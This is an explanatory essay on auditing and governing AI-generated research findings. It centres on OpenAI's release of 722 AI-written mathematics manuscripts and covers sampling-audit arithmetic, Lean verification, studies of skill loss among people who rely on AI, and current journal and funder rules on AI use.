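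Bugs in proof checkers are the easiest problem to deal with. Boldt cites one in Lean's kernel that Leonardo de Moura, the language's creator, described in August 2026. Once the maintainers fix such a bug, anyone can recheck the exported proofs with the repaired kernel, often within minutes. A bug in software that analyses clinical trials could take years to correct if nobody had kept the original data.

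The developer or author shouldn't be the only one who can withdraw acceptance. Authors retire, companies lose interest in old products, and both may be embarrassed by a mistake. A journal or learned society should be able to mark a finding as doubtful if nobody responds to concerns about it by a deadline.

New evidence can also make an earlier finding safer to rely on. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so after the Lean verification in November, a mathematician who had relied on that claim no longer needed OpenAI's manuscript to be right.

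### How small doubts add up

Many arguments fail if any one of their premises is false. If such an argument rests on 20 independent findings, each true with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

With 69 findings, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.5. The assumption of independence matters less here than it did for agreement between models. However the errors are related, the probability that all 20 findings are true lies between 0.80, if no two are ever wrong together, and 0.99, if they are always all right or all wrong. The second case could arise if one AI system produced all 20 with the same hidden fault. The argument's premises would then be more likely to all be true, but a single discovery could overturn them all at once.

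Each of these findings easily passes a threshold of 0.90, but a conclusion that needs all 20 has a probability of only 0.82 and doesn't pass. A community that judges findings one at a time can therefore act on conclusions it would have rejected. For the conclusion to reach 0.95, each of the 20 findings would need a probability of about 0.997.

Researchers can often fix this by rechecking one premise. If a conclusion depends on 19 premises that are each true with probability 0.999 and one with probability 0.85, its probability is 0.83. Raising the weak premise to 0.999 increases that to 0.98, while further work on the other 19 would add at most two percentage points.

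### Auditing a large output

When a system produces more findings than people can check, they can check a random sample. Suppose 2% of the findings are wrong. Solving the formula for a run of correct answers, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, for n gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of including at least one error:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 checks. This assumes that reviewers notice every error they come across. If they notice only 70%, the rate of errors they can detect falls from 2% to 1.4%, and they need 213 checks.

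| Share of findings that are wrong | Checks needed if reviewers notice every error | Checks needed if they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |

The audit estimates the error rate but leaves errors in the manuscripts it doesn't check. If 2% of 722 manuscripts were wrong, about 14 would contain an error. An audit of 149 would find about three of these on average and leave 11 in circulation. Three errors in 149 checks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, so the community would know that some manuscripts were wrong but not exactly how many.

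Auditors should also check the findings that other work depends on most, whether or not the random sample includes them. They have to report the two sets separately, because heavily used findings may be more or less reliable than the rest.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 published problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

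*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. That figure overstates how many have been proved in Lean. If Buzzard is right that the code does not cover the paper's main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases, and each case is a different manuscript, then the code covers the main theorem of about 250 manuscripts, or 35% of the 719 that remain.

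OpenAI was fairly open about the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs may be wrong. A company representative said about half the manuscripts were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also promised to withdraw any manuscript it couldn't repair.

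OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, together 2.4% of the release. Nobody can infer an error rate from these 17, because they aren't a random sample and the revisions ranged from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. Fakti.bg says OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. If an internal audit could find the error within a day, OpenAI could have run that audit before the release.

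Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers have had mixed experiences with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

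Nobody has measured how many of these manuscripts mathematicians could check in a year, so this estimate is rough. If the 42% applies to manuscripts, about 420 have no Lean proof. Checking them at one week each would take one specialist about nine years, or a hundred specialists about a month. A week is optimistic for a hard proof, since major results usually need months or years of review. By contrast, OpenAI says producing the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

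The right hundred people are also hard to find. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered only seven relevant. Infobae quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut as saying that even reading the abstracts, about 40 pages of them, was overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let specialists start with results whose proofs they didn't need to check line by line.

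On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including the Yang–Mills proof. Hindustan Times reports that this proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Outside mathematicians can't check the proof until OpenAI releases it, so they have no reason to accept it yet.

An audit should have a specialist compare the formal statement with the paper's claim for every manuscript with Lean code, since the comparison is quick. For the others, auditors should sample families rather than single manuscripts, because the sign error affected three related papers and other errors may cluster similarly. If 7 of the 372 families had a wrong main result, a random sample of 129 families would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

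The claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture should be near the top of a separate list of heavily used results. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Computer scientists have published many theorems that begin "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true". If they drop this condition and the proof then fails, they will have to find and correct every paper that omitted it. They can avoid this by keeping the condition until specialists or Lean have checked the proof.

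OpenAI documents changes to the release well, recording each correction as a new version and leaving the earlier ones public. But it hasn't named the model it used, and according to Leech and colleagues it supplied prompts for only ten of the results. If someone finds a fault in the model, outsiders may not be able to tell which of OpenAI's later results it affects. OpenAI also hosts the repository itself, though its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is exploring alternatives run by the mathematical community.

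### Whether people keep the ability to check

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that experienced people may lose a skill within months of starting to use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

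| Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have become less attentive after getting used to the system's prompts. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. Since AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, the patients or the workload had probably changed too. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors'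 unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lost.

Other people may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

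Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the groups at random, their result is better evidence of cause and effect than the endoscopy study. Their study covered only one library, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored well, whereas those who let it do the work scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the better programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

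*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which supports the idea that the type of help matters. Among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, those who had practised mathematics with a standard chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than those who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

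None of these studies tested whether scientists can still find an error in a proof or a data analysis. A community can test this during its audits by planting known errors in some papers and telling reviewers in advance that it will do so. The share of planted errors they find also determines whether an audit needs 149 checks or 213. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that early-career researchers carry out and debug their own work without AI until they are competent, and consider repeating published work by hand valuable training. Doctoral students could therefore learn to check findings while helping with the audit.

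### What current rules require

Existing rules are strongest in requiring a named person to take responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to disclose AI use and doesn't allow an AI system to be an author. The *Science* journals also ask for the tool, its version and the full prompts. The preprint server arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. When an author withdraws a preprint, its earlier versions stay public.

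Funders have mostly regulated grant applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has refused applications substantially developed by AI and limited each researcher to six applications a year. These rules protect its reviewers from having to read too many proposals, but they don't provide for tracking findings after a grant ends.

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* are broader but not binding. Under the original 2024 text, researchers should remain responsible for their output, say which tools they used substantially (for example, by giving the name, version and date), and share prompts and outputs where relevant. It also recommends that research organisations train people to verify what AI produces. The Commission issued a fourth edition in October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni count it among guidance that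 rests mainly on accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification.

The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used in mathematical work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed this advice only in part. Boldt would require a formal proof and disclosure of the prompts and exact software before publication, and complains that existing norms require neither.

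| What the community needs | Rules that help | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who answers for the finding | Nearly all journals and arXiv | A successor when that person leaves |
| The system and version behind it | The *Science* journals, the Commission's guidelines and the mathematics advisory group | One searchable record across papers, and developers that name their models |
| A list of who depends on it | Ordinary citations | Marks for the findings an argument can't do without, including those nobody understands |
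| A way to reopen it | Journals' retraction procedures | A duty to look for similar errors and to warn the authors of later papers |
| People able to check it | The Commission's advice on training | Regular tests of what people can do without AI |

Journals already have procedures for withdrawing findings, whether or not AI was involved. The Committee on Publication Ethics advises editors to consider a retraction when there is clear evidence that findings are unreliable, and an expression of concern when the evidence is inconclusive. But these procedures usually begin with a complaint about one paper, and an error in an AI system may affect hundreds of papers in different journals.

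Funders are well placed to fill some of the gaps. Heidari and Mohseni propose that applicants submit an AI-use plan, like the data management plans many funders already require. The plan could also name the person who will maintain the record of AI-produced findings after the grant ends, and set aside money to check a random sample of those findings.
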